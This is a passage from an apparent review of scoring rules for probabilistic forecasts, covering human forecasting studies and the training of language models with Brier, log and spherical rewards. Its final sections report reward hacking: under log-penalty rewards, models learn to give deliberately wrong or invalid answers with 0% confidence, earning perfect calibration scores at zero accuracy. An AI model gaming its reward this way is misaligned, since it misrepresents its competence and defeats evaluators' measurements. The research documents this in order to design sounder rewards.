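A floor can also reward dishonest forecasts. When Ye and colleagues compare models with the market, they raise the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% whenever it is lower. On a yes/no question, a forecast of zero then has no loss if the answer is no and a capped loss if it is yes. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% has an expected loss of 0.0144 when reporting 0.2% and 0.0138 when reporting zero. Reporting zero gives a lower expected loss for any nonzero belief below about 0.27%, which is e times the floor. If the benchmark instead raises any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring either outcome, honest reporting again minimizes expected loss, but all forecasts below 0.1% get the same score.

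Parulekar and Liu's constant ε avoids both problems by limiting the weight near zero without changing the forecast. A forecast of zero therefore gets a finite penalty, and the rule stays strictly proper. Earlier work on the same task handled zeros by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

In Ye and colleagues' results, the Brier score and a floored log score rank two models in opposite orders. Without research tools, Nemotron 3 Super had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, 0.882 against 0.896 on the doubled scale. On the log comparison with the market, where higher is better, gpt-oss-120b led by −1.378 to −1.516. The same reversal appeared in both settings with tools, but the Brier gaps there were smaller than the variation between runs. The reversal may be because Nemotron more often gave the actual outcome almost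 no chance. However, most questions had more than two options, so how each model spread its remaining probability could also have contributed.

### The dispute over unbounded penalties

Some theorists regard the log score's harshness as a merit. In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) shows that only the log score satisfies additivity, strict properness and locality, which means that the score depends only on the probability given to what was observed. On this view the infinite penalty needs no separate justification, because it follows from these requirements. Benedetti treats the Brier score for a single event as an approximation to the log score that is good for probabilities near 50% but poor for the 1% event above.

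A second defence comes from betting. Merkle and Steyvers cite Johnstone, who links the log score to a "Kelly bettor", a gambler whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. This gambler divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probability they give each one. Each result multiplies their wealth in proportion to the probability they gave it, so the logarithm of their wealth rises and falls with their log score. If an outcome they put nothing on happens, they lose everything and have nothing left to bet. At the same odds, the wealth of a gambler using the 2% forecast would grow by about 3.4% per question, on average, relative to that of one using 0.01%.

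The economist Reinhard Selten saw the same property as a defect. Merkle and Steyvers report his objection that a forecaster who wrongly says 0 or 1 once can never recover, whatever else they get right. The objection is strongest where the zero might be an accident of rounding or the recorded outcome might be wrong. In a control test, Sharma and colleagues deliberately corrupted 5% of the labels. A model that gave every true answer a probability of 1 would have a log loss of 0.46 against those labels, even with their floor on probabilities, and a Brier score of only 0.05.

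The betting argument is persuasive when someone will stake everything on the forecasts. Few users of a chatbot's probabilities do that, but some decisions come close, such as removing a safeguard because a model assigned a failure zero probability. In those cases, a bounded score can make a ruinous forecast look like an ordinary mistake.

### Test sets where almost nothing happens

If ten of 1,000 questions resolve yes, a model that always says 0% is right 99% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.01. That looks far better than the 0.103 that put Claude Opus 4.6 first in ConfidenceBench, although a constant 0% forecast gives no information about which questions will resolve yes. Forecast-verification guidance from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast of high quality and little value.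 Yes/no warnings have a similar problem, as Ferro and Stephenson note in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, because the traditional measures of such warnings shrink to trivial values as events become rarer.

A skill score compares the model with a forecaster who states the base rate every time:

skill = 1 − (model's average loss) / (base-rate forecaster's average loss).

A perfect model has a skill score of 1, a model no better than the base rate scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the Brier score, Murphy's decomposition makes the skill score equal to (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty, so a model gains credit only by separating more likely events from less likely ones, and loses credit for calibration error.

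In the next table, the third model gives 20 questions a 30% probability each, and six of those events happen. It gives the other 980 a probability of 0.4%, and four of those happen.

| Forecasts | Brier | Brier skill | Log loss (floor 0.001) | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0100 | −1% | 0.0691 | −23% |
| Always 1% (the base rate) | 0.0099 | 0% | 0.0560 | 0% |
| 30% on 20 questions, 0.4% on the rest | 0.0082 | 17% | 0.0382 | 32% |

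The raw Brier scores differ by less than 0.002, but the skill scores show that only the third model's forecasts contain information about individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares Brier scores with base-rate baselines for this reason. It tested language models on prediction-market questions without letting them look anything up.

Skill scores don't change the order of models that answered the same questions, because every model's loss is divided by the same number. They make scores easier to interpret and to compare across test sets with different base rates. They are also noisy when events are few. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows by simulation that in small samples even perfect predictions can score worse than always predicting the observed base rate. If 100 questions each have a 1% chance of resolving yes, there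 is a 37% chance that none does, and then a forecaster who always said 0% gets a perfect Brier score and beats one who correctly said 1%.

### Judging only the disasters that happened

Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that happened is worse than also counting the many uneventful cases, even though those cases provide little information. On questions that resolved yes, no forecaster can beat a model that assigns a probability of 100% to everything.

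*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how public debate creates an incentive to exaggerate risks. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects to be tried for every missed disaster but never questioned about a false alarm has good reason to overstate the danger.

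To measure the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 values of a quantity whose variance was one-third predictable and two-thirds noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall bell curve. The "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes only |
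|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist ranked best on the extreme cases, even though it was by far the worst forecaster overall. This reversal disappeared when the predictable part was large enough for the perfect forecaster to anticipate most extremes.

The log score is strictly proper, but selecting cases by their outcome destroys that property. In general, if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on what happened, forecasters do best by inflating the probability of outcomes with high weights. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that sorting forecasts by outcome introduces a bias even if the forecasts are calibrated. Its example is a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then evaluates its demand forecast. A test of AI forecasters would have the same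 flaw if all its questions came from headlines about things that had happened.

An evaluator can safely group cases by the forecast instead, for example by checking everything a model put above 20%. Another remedy keeps all the cases but gives weight only to high thresholds. Lerch and colleagues took every threshold above the 95th percentile, used the Brier rule to score the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome falling below it, and added up the results. The perfect forecaster came first again with 0.018, just ahead of the unconditional one at 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575. In their first experiments, where one of two competing forecasts was the true distribution, this weighting did not make real differences easier to detect. The ordinary log score did at least as well for distant thresholds. This is expected in theory, because the most powerful test in that situation compares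 the logarithms of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the data.

Weighting cannot solve every problem with extremes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell apart forecasts that differ in features such as the largest possible value of a quantity, or how quickly the chances fall as values grow. For example, a perfect forecast of financial losses could be mixed with one part in a million of a second forecast that has far more extreme losses. The mixture has the second forecast's tail, so it implies a very different worst case. But it gives every outcome at least 99.9999% of its original probability, so its expected log loss rises by at most about 0.000001. Brehmer and Strokorb derive a similar bound for every proper rule, and it shrinks to zero with the share mixed in.

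This result does not apply to questions with a fixed threshold, such as whether losses will exceed $1 billion. Any strictly proper rule can score those, but it is difficult to get enough cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which is about AI models that predict numerical values from tables of data, cautions that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

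## Human forecasts scored again under other rules

Invented forecasts can show that scoring rules may disagree, but not how often they do in practice. To find out, several researchers took probabilities that people had already stated, scored them against the same outcomes under different rules, and compared the rankings. Most found that the order barely changed, but one study of ten people found almost no relation between the Brier ranking and the log ranking.

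The usual measure of agreement is the rank correlation. It is 1 if two rules put everybody in the same order, close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n people, and d for the number of places each person moves,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

### Studies that found near agreement

Staël von Holstein (1970) reported two early experiments in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*. In one, 72 people gave probabilities for stock prices in ten sessions, with five possible outcomes per question. In the other, 30 people forecast the weather, with three to eight possible outcomes. He concluded that changing the scoring rule hardly altered people's rankings, at least for average scores. Winkler (1971) reached a similar conclusion from forecasts of American football.

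Bickel reexamined these results and added a larger set from Stanford University. The midterm exam in its introductory graduate course on decision analysis had 15 questions with four options each. Students gave a probability for every option, and the log score determined their marks. Bickel also scored five years of exams, from 1,030 students, under the other two rules. The table shows the rank correlations between rules for people's overall scores.

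| Forecasts | People | Options per question | Brier and log | Brier and spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 72 | 5 | 0.864 | 0.855 |
| Weather | 30 | 3 to 8 | 0.876 | 0.982 |
| Stanford exam | 1,030 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

(The 0.855 may be a misprint, since the Brier and spherical rankings had a correlation of at least 0.949 in every single session of that experiment.)

Individuals can move many places between two rankings even when the rankings are highly correlated. In a class of 200, about the size of one Stanford year, a rank correlation of 0.991 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of nearly eight places. In the weather experiment, Bickel found that one of the 30 people ranked 11 places higher under the Brier score than under the log score, and 15 places higher under the spherical score. Another person ranked nine places lower under either.

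Students' ranks changed more on single exam questions. On an average question, one student in ten would have dropped in rank by about 5% of the class or more under the Brier score compared with the log score. On one question the figure was 21%. Some students would also have had an obvious complaint under the Brier and spherical scores, because they gave the right answer a higher probability than a classmate did but would still have scored lower. Such cases occurred on all 15 questions in all five years. On one question, the most extreme case under the spherical score would have involved 30.7% of the class.

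### Ten forecasters and 21 world events

Merkle and Steyvers challenged the reassuring view in 2013. Their data came from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a website where more than 1,000 members of the public forecast world events such as changes of leader and new conflicts between nations. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, supported the work. People chose which questions to answer, so few had answered the same ones. The study's largest comparison on a common set of questions had ten people and 21 yes/no events.

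The table lists the ten forecasters from best to worst under the log score. Lower scores are better. The last column gives each person's rank under a rule from the beta family with α = 9 and β = 3. This rule puts most of its weight on probabilities around 0.75.

| Forecaster | Log loss | Log rank | Brier score | Brier rank | Beta rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.17 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.20 | 6 | 1 |
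| 3 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.23 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6 | 0.31 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.31 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 8 | 0.21 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.20 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 10 | 0.16 | 3 | 3 |

The Brier and log rankings have a correlation of only 0.15. Ranks typically differ by 3.7 places between the two, only slightly less than the 4.1 expected from a random ordering. The beta rule's ranking correlates much more strongly with the Brier ranking (0.81) than with the log ranking (0.31).

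Forecasters 1 and 5 have nearly the same Brier score, but the log score ranks forecaster 5 first and forecaster 1 last. Merkle and Steyvers explain that forecaster 1 tended to give extreme probabilities, and the log score heavily penalized the wrong ones. They couldn't publish the real forecasts, but their appendix has an artificial set made to resemble them. Scoring that set reproduces the published order under both the Brier and log scores, so it is a good guide to what happened with the real forecasts.

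In the artificial set, forecaster 1 gave a probability of exactly 0% to 16 of the 21 events, and two of those 16 happened. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers changed every 0 to 0.0001 and every 1 to 0.9999, so each of the two misses added 9.21 to forecaster 1's log loss. Together they made up 82% of the total of 22.5. Under the Brier score, the same two misses accounted for 2 of forecaster 1's 3.4 penalty points. That is also a large share, but the other forecasters had accumulated penalties steadily on other questions, so forecaster 1 still placed third.

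Forecaster 7, by contrast, never went below 18% or above 64% in the artificial set, and many of the answers were close to 50%. Forecaster 7 ranked only sixth under the Brier score, but second under the log score and first under the beta rule, which heavily penalizes high probabilities for events that don't happen.

The published scores also show how much the log score favors cautious forecasts. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, and would have beaten seven of the ten forecasters under the log score but only two under the Brier score.

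### Why the studies disagree

The number of options cannot explain the low correlation. Bickel simulated single questions answered by 200 people and found that the average correlation between Brier and log scores fell from 1.000 with two options to 0.983 with four and 0.956 with eight. The two rules disagreed most on the yes/no forecasts, where these results would lead us to expect the closest agreement.

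Machete complains that Bickel found different rankings but "failed to see why". In fact, Bickel attributed the differences to the log score being the only rule that ignores how people spread probability over the wrong options. That explanation fits the exam but not the reversals on yes/no questions, which come from the rules' different weight functions.

Extreme forecasts account for most of the difference. Bickel's simulations included no confident mistakes, because every simulated person gave the right answer at least as much probability as a blind guess would. The Stanford students had a strong reason to avoid such mistakes, since giving a right answer zero probability even once would have earned an infinitely bad mark. In the artificial version of the world-event data, 49 of the 210 forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and six of them were wrong. Those six made up a third of the group's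 total log loss.

The next table scores the artificial set three times, each time replacing 0% with a different number, to show how much the scores depend on these few forecasts. Forecasts of 100% drop by as much as forecasts of 0% rise, and all others stay the same.

| Value used in place of 0 | Forecaster 1's rank under log loss | Rank correlation of Brier and log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10th | 0.15 |
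| 0.001 | 6th | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 5th | 0.83 |

With 0.01 in place of zero, the correlation is close to what Staël von Holstein found. The first two values are also the probability floors of the AI benchmarks Typedbench and Forecast-Dojo. On these forecasts, the choice between those two floors would by itself determine whether the log ranking looks unrelated to the Brier ranking or moderately similar to it.

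The rule people expect to be scored by may also matter. The weather forecasters in Staël von Holstein's experiment received feedback based on the Brier score, which gave them less reason to avoid assigning a probability of zero, and their rankings shifted more under the log score than the Stanford students' did. But the two groups also differed in size, subject and number of options, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule.

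In a short test, the result also depends on luck. Only three of the 21 events in the artificial set happened. One was the fourth event, to which forecaster 1 gave 0% and three other forecasters gave about 90%. If that event had not happened, forecaster 1 would have come fourth under the log score instead of tenth, and the rank correlation would have been 0.79 instead of 0.15.

With more questions, a single surprise would matter less, so less disagreement between the rules would come from luck. The rules would still disagree somewhat because they weight errors differently. If events to which a forecaster gives zero probability keep happening one time in eight, as they did for forecaster 1, the log score will stay poor however many questions there are, while the Brier score may remain respectable.

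The number of forecasters affects the correlation's precision more than its size. In Bickel's simulations with four options, going from 200 people to ten lowered the average Brier–log correlation only from 0.983 to 0.963. But if Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for their correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.7. They weren't a random sample, because Merkle and Steyvers picked people who had answered the same questions, and the interval doesn't account for luck in the events. Removing forecaster 1 alone raises the correlation to 0.38.

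The ten forecasters' results show that the Brier and log scores can rank real people very differently on the same yes/no questions, but not how common such disagreement is. Merkle and Steyvers say that the correlations may vary less in larger groups, although larger groups also create more chances for people to change places in the ranking.

### Individuals against the average forecast

Merkle and Steyvers also studied a simpler question with many more people. They compared each of 624 people, all of whom had forecast at least eight events, with the average forecast on the same events. The average of many people's judgments often beats most of the individuals, a pattern known as the wisdom of crowds.

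Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of the 624, or 83%. Under the log score, the share was also just above 80%. The choice between these two rules, the most popular ones, made almost no difference here, even though it had changed the ranking of the ten forecasters. The average forecast is partly protected from the log score's largest penalties because it can be exactly zero only if everyone forecasts zero.

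Under a lopsided rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average beat only 333 people, or 53%, and the 95% interval of 49% to 57% includes an even split. This rule's heaviest penalties are for low probabilities given to events that happen. The researchers had coded the events so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The average was good at predicting that things would stay the same, but it gave low probabilities to some of the changes that occurred. Individuals predicted change more often, so they avoided more of the heavy penalties.

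This is weaker evidence against the wisdom of crowds than it may appear. The rule gives practically the same score to any forecast between about 70% and 100%, so the score doesn't reflect distinctions that most users would care about. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend the rule, and they accept that the effect might shrink less if they excluded rules with such flat stretches. Still, someone who mainly wants warning of upheavals has a reason to weight low forecasts heavily, and the average forecast may give them little advantage over a typical individual's.

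Within the beta family, rules with the same ratio of α to β tended to give similar rankings, except when the ratio was very lopsided. These comparisons covered only positive values of α and β, for which the largest possible penalty is finite. The log score has both at zero, just outside that range, and its penalty for a confident miss has no limit. That may explain why the correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15, even though both have α equal to β.

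### Which score predicts correct yes/no judgments

Rank correlations show how far two scores agree, but not which one is more useful. Douven and Marjieh (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, used a large set of human probability judgments to test which score best predicted how often people's plain judgments were correct. They turned probabilities into plain judgments by setting a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a person counts as believing a statement only if they gave it a probability above 80%. Philosophers call this the Lockean view of belief.

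The spherical score was the best predictor at lower thresholds, and Power 3 was the best at higher ones. Power 3 belongs to a group of rules that replace the Brier score's squares with other powers. The Brier and log scores were rarely the best.

If the lower thresholds were near one half, the spherical score's success fits its weight function, which is highest at 0.5. The same reasoning would favor the log score at high thresholds, since its weight grows as the probability approaches 1, but it did not do best there. A likely reason is that a threshold judgment is either right or wrong. A wrong answer given at 99.99% counts as one mistake, just like a wrong answer given at 90%, but the log score penalizes it four times as much. A few such answers can make a person's log score a poor guide to how many of their judgments were correct.

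Douven and Marjieh also tested why the scores worked. Much of their success came from rewarding calibration and sharpness, but the spherical and Brier scores predicted correct judgments even after the analysis accounted for both.

The result applies to people who need plain judgments and care only about how many are right. A different standard would favor a different rule. For example, the log score would be the best rule by construction if the aim were to predict the long-run wealth of the Kelly bettor from the previous section.

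## Language models trained under different scoring rules

Developers also use scoring rules to train language models, and the choice of rule can then change the forecasts themselves as well as their ranking. To test this, Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, each time with a different strictly proper rule as the reward, and compared the five models with each other and with the original.

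### From score to reward

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The researchers used 7,076 for training, 27.0% of which resolved yes, and kept 965 for testing, 28.5% of which did.

1. The model reads a question, along with summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date.
2. It writes eight separate responses, each ending in a probability.
3. The scoring rule turns each probability and the known outcome into a reward.
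4. The training program subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one.
5. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The rewards were the log score, the Brier score with its sign flipped, the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) has most of its weight around 0.2, and Beta(8,8) around 0.5. Training limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

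All five rules give an honest forecast the best expected reward, but they can move a model's forecasts in different directions on a single question. Suppose a group has three responses, with forecasts of 5%, 20% and 50%, and the event happens. The table shows each reward minus the group's average.

| Forecast | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.305 | −1.230 | −0.282 |
| 20% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.092 |
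| 50% | +0.348 | +1.073 | +0.373 |

The log reward makes the 20% response more likely because the 5% forecast scores so badly that it lowers the average. The Brier and spherical rewards make the 20% response less likely.

Scoring rules also differ in how strongly they penalize a given mistake. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce text using the Brier and spherical scores instead of the usual log loss. In their example with 100 possible outcomes, the best forecast puts 90.1% on one outcome and 0.1% on each of the others. A model that puts 100% on the likeliest outcome has an infinitely bad expected log score. Its expected spherical score, however, is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011 for the best forecast, so training on that score does very little to correct the error.

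The training method can also undermine a proper scoring rule's incentive for honesty. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, a step that Turtel and colleagues left out to preserve this incentive. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in large groups, this step trains the model towards a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs.

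Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the model's forecasts all lie close to 20%. Brier rewards then vary about four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the target to (0.2/4) / (0.2/4 + 0.8), or 5.9%, so training would push an honest forecaster towards overconfidence. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, this division worsened the models' probabilities but hardly changed how often their top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

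### How the five models ranked

Each model answered every test question five times, and the table averages over all the answers. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Length is in tokens.

| Reward used in training | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Average length |
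|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.7511** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

The Brier-trained model has the best Brier score but only the fourth-best ECE of the five trained models. The log-trained model has the best log score and the best ECE.

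Turtel and colleagues also graded the models with the other three rules, and the results don't support the idea that each model does best on the score it was trained for.

| Test score | Best model | Rank of the model trained on that score |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Brier-trained | 1st of 5 |
| Log | log-trained | 1st of 5 |
| Spherical | Brier-trained | 3rd of 5 |
| Beta(2,8) | log-trained | 3rd of 5 |
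| Beta(8,8) | Brier-trained | 5th of 5 |

The model trained with the Beta(8,8) reward scored poorly even when measured by that same reward. A likely reason is that the reward's weight at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5. Most of the questions resolved no, and this reward barely rewarded the model for distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% one.

### How far to trust the ranking

The evidence that training helped is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the leading models. Turtel and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the test questions at random 2,000 times. The Brier-trained model improved on the original by 0.0213, with a 95% interval from 0.0118 to 0.0314. The Brier-trained and log-trained models differ by 0.0005, which is far too small a difference to show which is better with 965 questions.

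The ranking also depends on how the evaluator uses the five answers. If the evaluator uses only one answer per question, the Beta(2,8)-trained model leads on the Brier score, the log score and ECE. If the evaluator takes the median of the five answers, the Brier-trained model leads on all five proper scores, including the log score, but is still fourth on ECE.

The researchers trained each model only once for the main comparison. Training involves random choices controlled by a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. They therefore trained the log and Brier versions again with three seeds each.

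| Measure | Log-trained, mean (range) | Brier-trained, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1651 (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
| Log | −0.5126 (−0.5184 to −0.5096) | −0.5242 (−0.5268 to −0.5195) |
| ECE | 0.0426 (0.0312 to 0.0632) | 0.0655 (0.0589 to 0.0732) |
| AUC | 0.7395 (0.7354 to 0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331 to 0.7521) |

The log-trained models now have the better average Brier score, reversing the original order, and the Brier-trained models no longer lead on AUC. Changing only the seed moved the Brier score by up to 0.0047, more than nine times the original gap.

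The log-trained models' advantage on the log score was more consistent, with all three beating all three Brier-trained models. If the reward made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The log-trained models also tended to have lower ECE, although the worst of them had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained model.

Other differences between the runs make it harder to attribute the results to the scoring rules. The Beta(8,8)-trained model wrote about seven times as much per answer as the spherical-trained one, so the five models did not use equal amounts of computing. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee better forecasts, since the model that wrote the most scored worst. All the runs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some rules better than others. In the three-response example, the log reward's signals were up to four times as large as the Brier reward's.

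Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs. The company's proprietary software built the questions, so outsiders would have trouble recreating the data. The company has an obvious interest in showing that this kind of training works, but it has no obvious stake in which scoring rule comes first.

### Bias, information and noise

Two language models can have nearly the same Brier score and still make different kinds of error. To look for such differences, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, which attributes differences in Brier score to bias, information and noise. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the remaining variation.

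The next table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement over the original model, as a percentage of the original model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the trained model got worse in that respect.

| Reward used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
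| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement. The log-trained model gained more from steadier forecasts, while the Brier-trained model gained more from forecasts that followed the outcomes. The same contrast appeared in the three-seed repeat. The estimated probability that the Brier-trained models had more information was above 99.9%, and the evidence that the log-trained models had less bias and less noise was equally strong. These estimates assume that the statistical model is right, and they come from one language model and one set of questions.

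The identical average AUCs in the repeat are compatible with the Brier-trained models' advantage in information, because noise also lowers the AUC and can hide the extra information in individual answers. Taking the median of several answers removes some of the noise. In the main experiment, this raised the Brier-trained model's AUC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log-trained model's from 0.741 to 0.752. Someone who can ask a model the same question several times might therefore prefer the Brier reward, but there is more reason to prefer the log reward when acting on a single answer.

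### A constant forecast with a better ECE

Reducing bias accounted for the largest part of the improvement under every reward except Beta(8,8), where information contributed about as much. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did. Most events in the question set don't happen, so a forecaster could get much of the same benefit by giving low probabilities without reading the questions.

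Suppose a forecaster answers 27% every time, because 27% of the training questions resolved yes. On the test questions, 28.5% did, so the ECE is 0.285 − 0.27 = 0.015. The other scores are

Brier score = 0.285 × 0.73² + 0.715 × 0.27² = 0.204

log score = 0.285 × ln 0.27 + 0.715 × ln 0.73 = −0.598.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier | Log | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 27% | 0.015 | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0.500 |
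| Log-trained model | 0.043 | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.741 |
| Brier-trained model | 0.057 | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.751 |
| Original model | 0.110 | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.725 |

Like the earlier forecaster who always said 0.4, this one has a better ECE than better-informed forecasters, including all five trained models. But its Brier and log scores are worse than even the original model's. The AUCs show that the trained models did not simply learn the base rate, although *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage models to do so in some set-ups.

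The survey also recommends comparing this kind of training with an external calibrator, a separate program that adjusts a model's probabilities afterwards, using the same data and amount of computation. That comparison would be useful here because a simple downward adjustment of the original model's forecasts might remove most of the bias. If it did, the main benefit of training would be the smaller improvements in information and noise.

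### Rewards for confidence in an answer

A model that rates its own answers can get a perfect Brier score and a perfect log score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A forecasting model cannot do this because it cannot change the event it has to predict.

One way to prevent this is to settle the answer before rewarding the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer quiz questions and then state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They rewarded only the confidence, using a log score with a probability floor. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

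On a different test of common-sense questions, the trained model had a slightly worse ECE than the original (0.293 against 0.282). But it had a better AUC (0.64 against 0.54), meaning it more often gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to judge calibration by ECE alone.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score instead. The method calculates the Brier penalty for each possible confidence value from 0% to 100%, then averages the penalties, weighting each by the internal probability the model gives to that value. Li and colleagues prove that this average is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the value closest to its real chance of being right. For one version of Meta's Llama model, average ECE over five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108.

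A log version of this method would need a probability floor. The model always assigns at least a tiny probability to "100%", so without a floor every wrong answer would have an infinite average penalty.

### Does the reward have to be bounded?

Developers often want a model to improve its answers and its confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p and it says so, its expected reward is

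p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a log penalty the expected reward is instead

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a reward of zero, so the model does better by giving one whenever its chance of answering correctly is below that threshold. The table also shows the effect of doubling the Brier penalty.

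| Chance of being right | One point minus Brier | One point minus double Brier | One point minus log loss | Deliberately wrong, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the most the penalty can increase when an answer given with the same confidence is right instead of wrong. For the Brier score, the largest increase is 1, which occurs when a model gives a right answer with 0% confidence. For the log score, the increase has no limit. They conclude that the scoring rule in such a reward should be bounded.

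In one experiment, a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to guess the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the log penalty, the model learned to do this nearly every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. When trained with the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.22. The Brier score is strictly proper, yet it ranks the useless model first because invalid answers are always wrong, exactly as 0% confidence predicts.

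The log penalty did not cause a collapse when Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model trained with the log penalty answered 59.5% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the one trained with the Brier penalty. The researchers suggest that the risk of collapse depends on the data and the size of the model.

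*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with more rewards and more data. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training with each reward. In the modified version of HotpotQA, some questions are missing paragraphs that the model needs.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
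|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One point minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| One point minus double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| One point minus 0.19 × log loss | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
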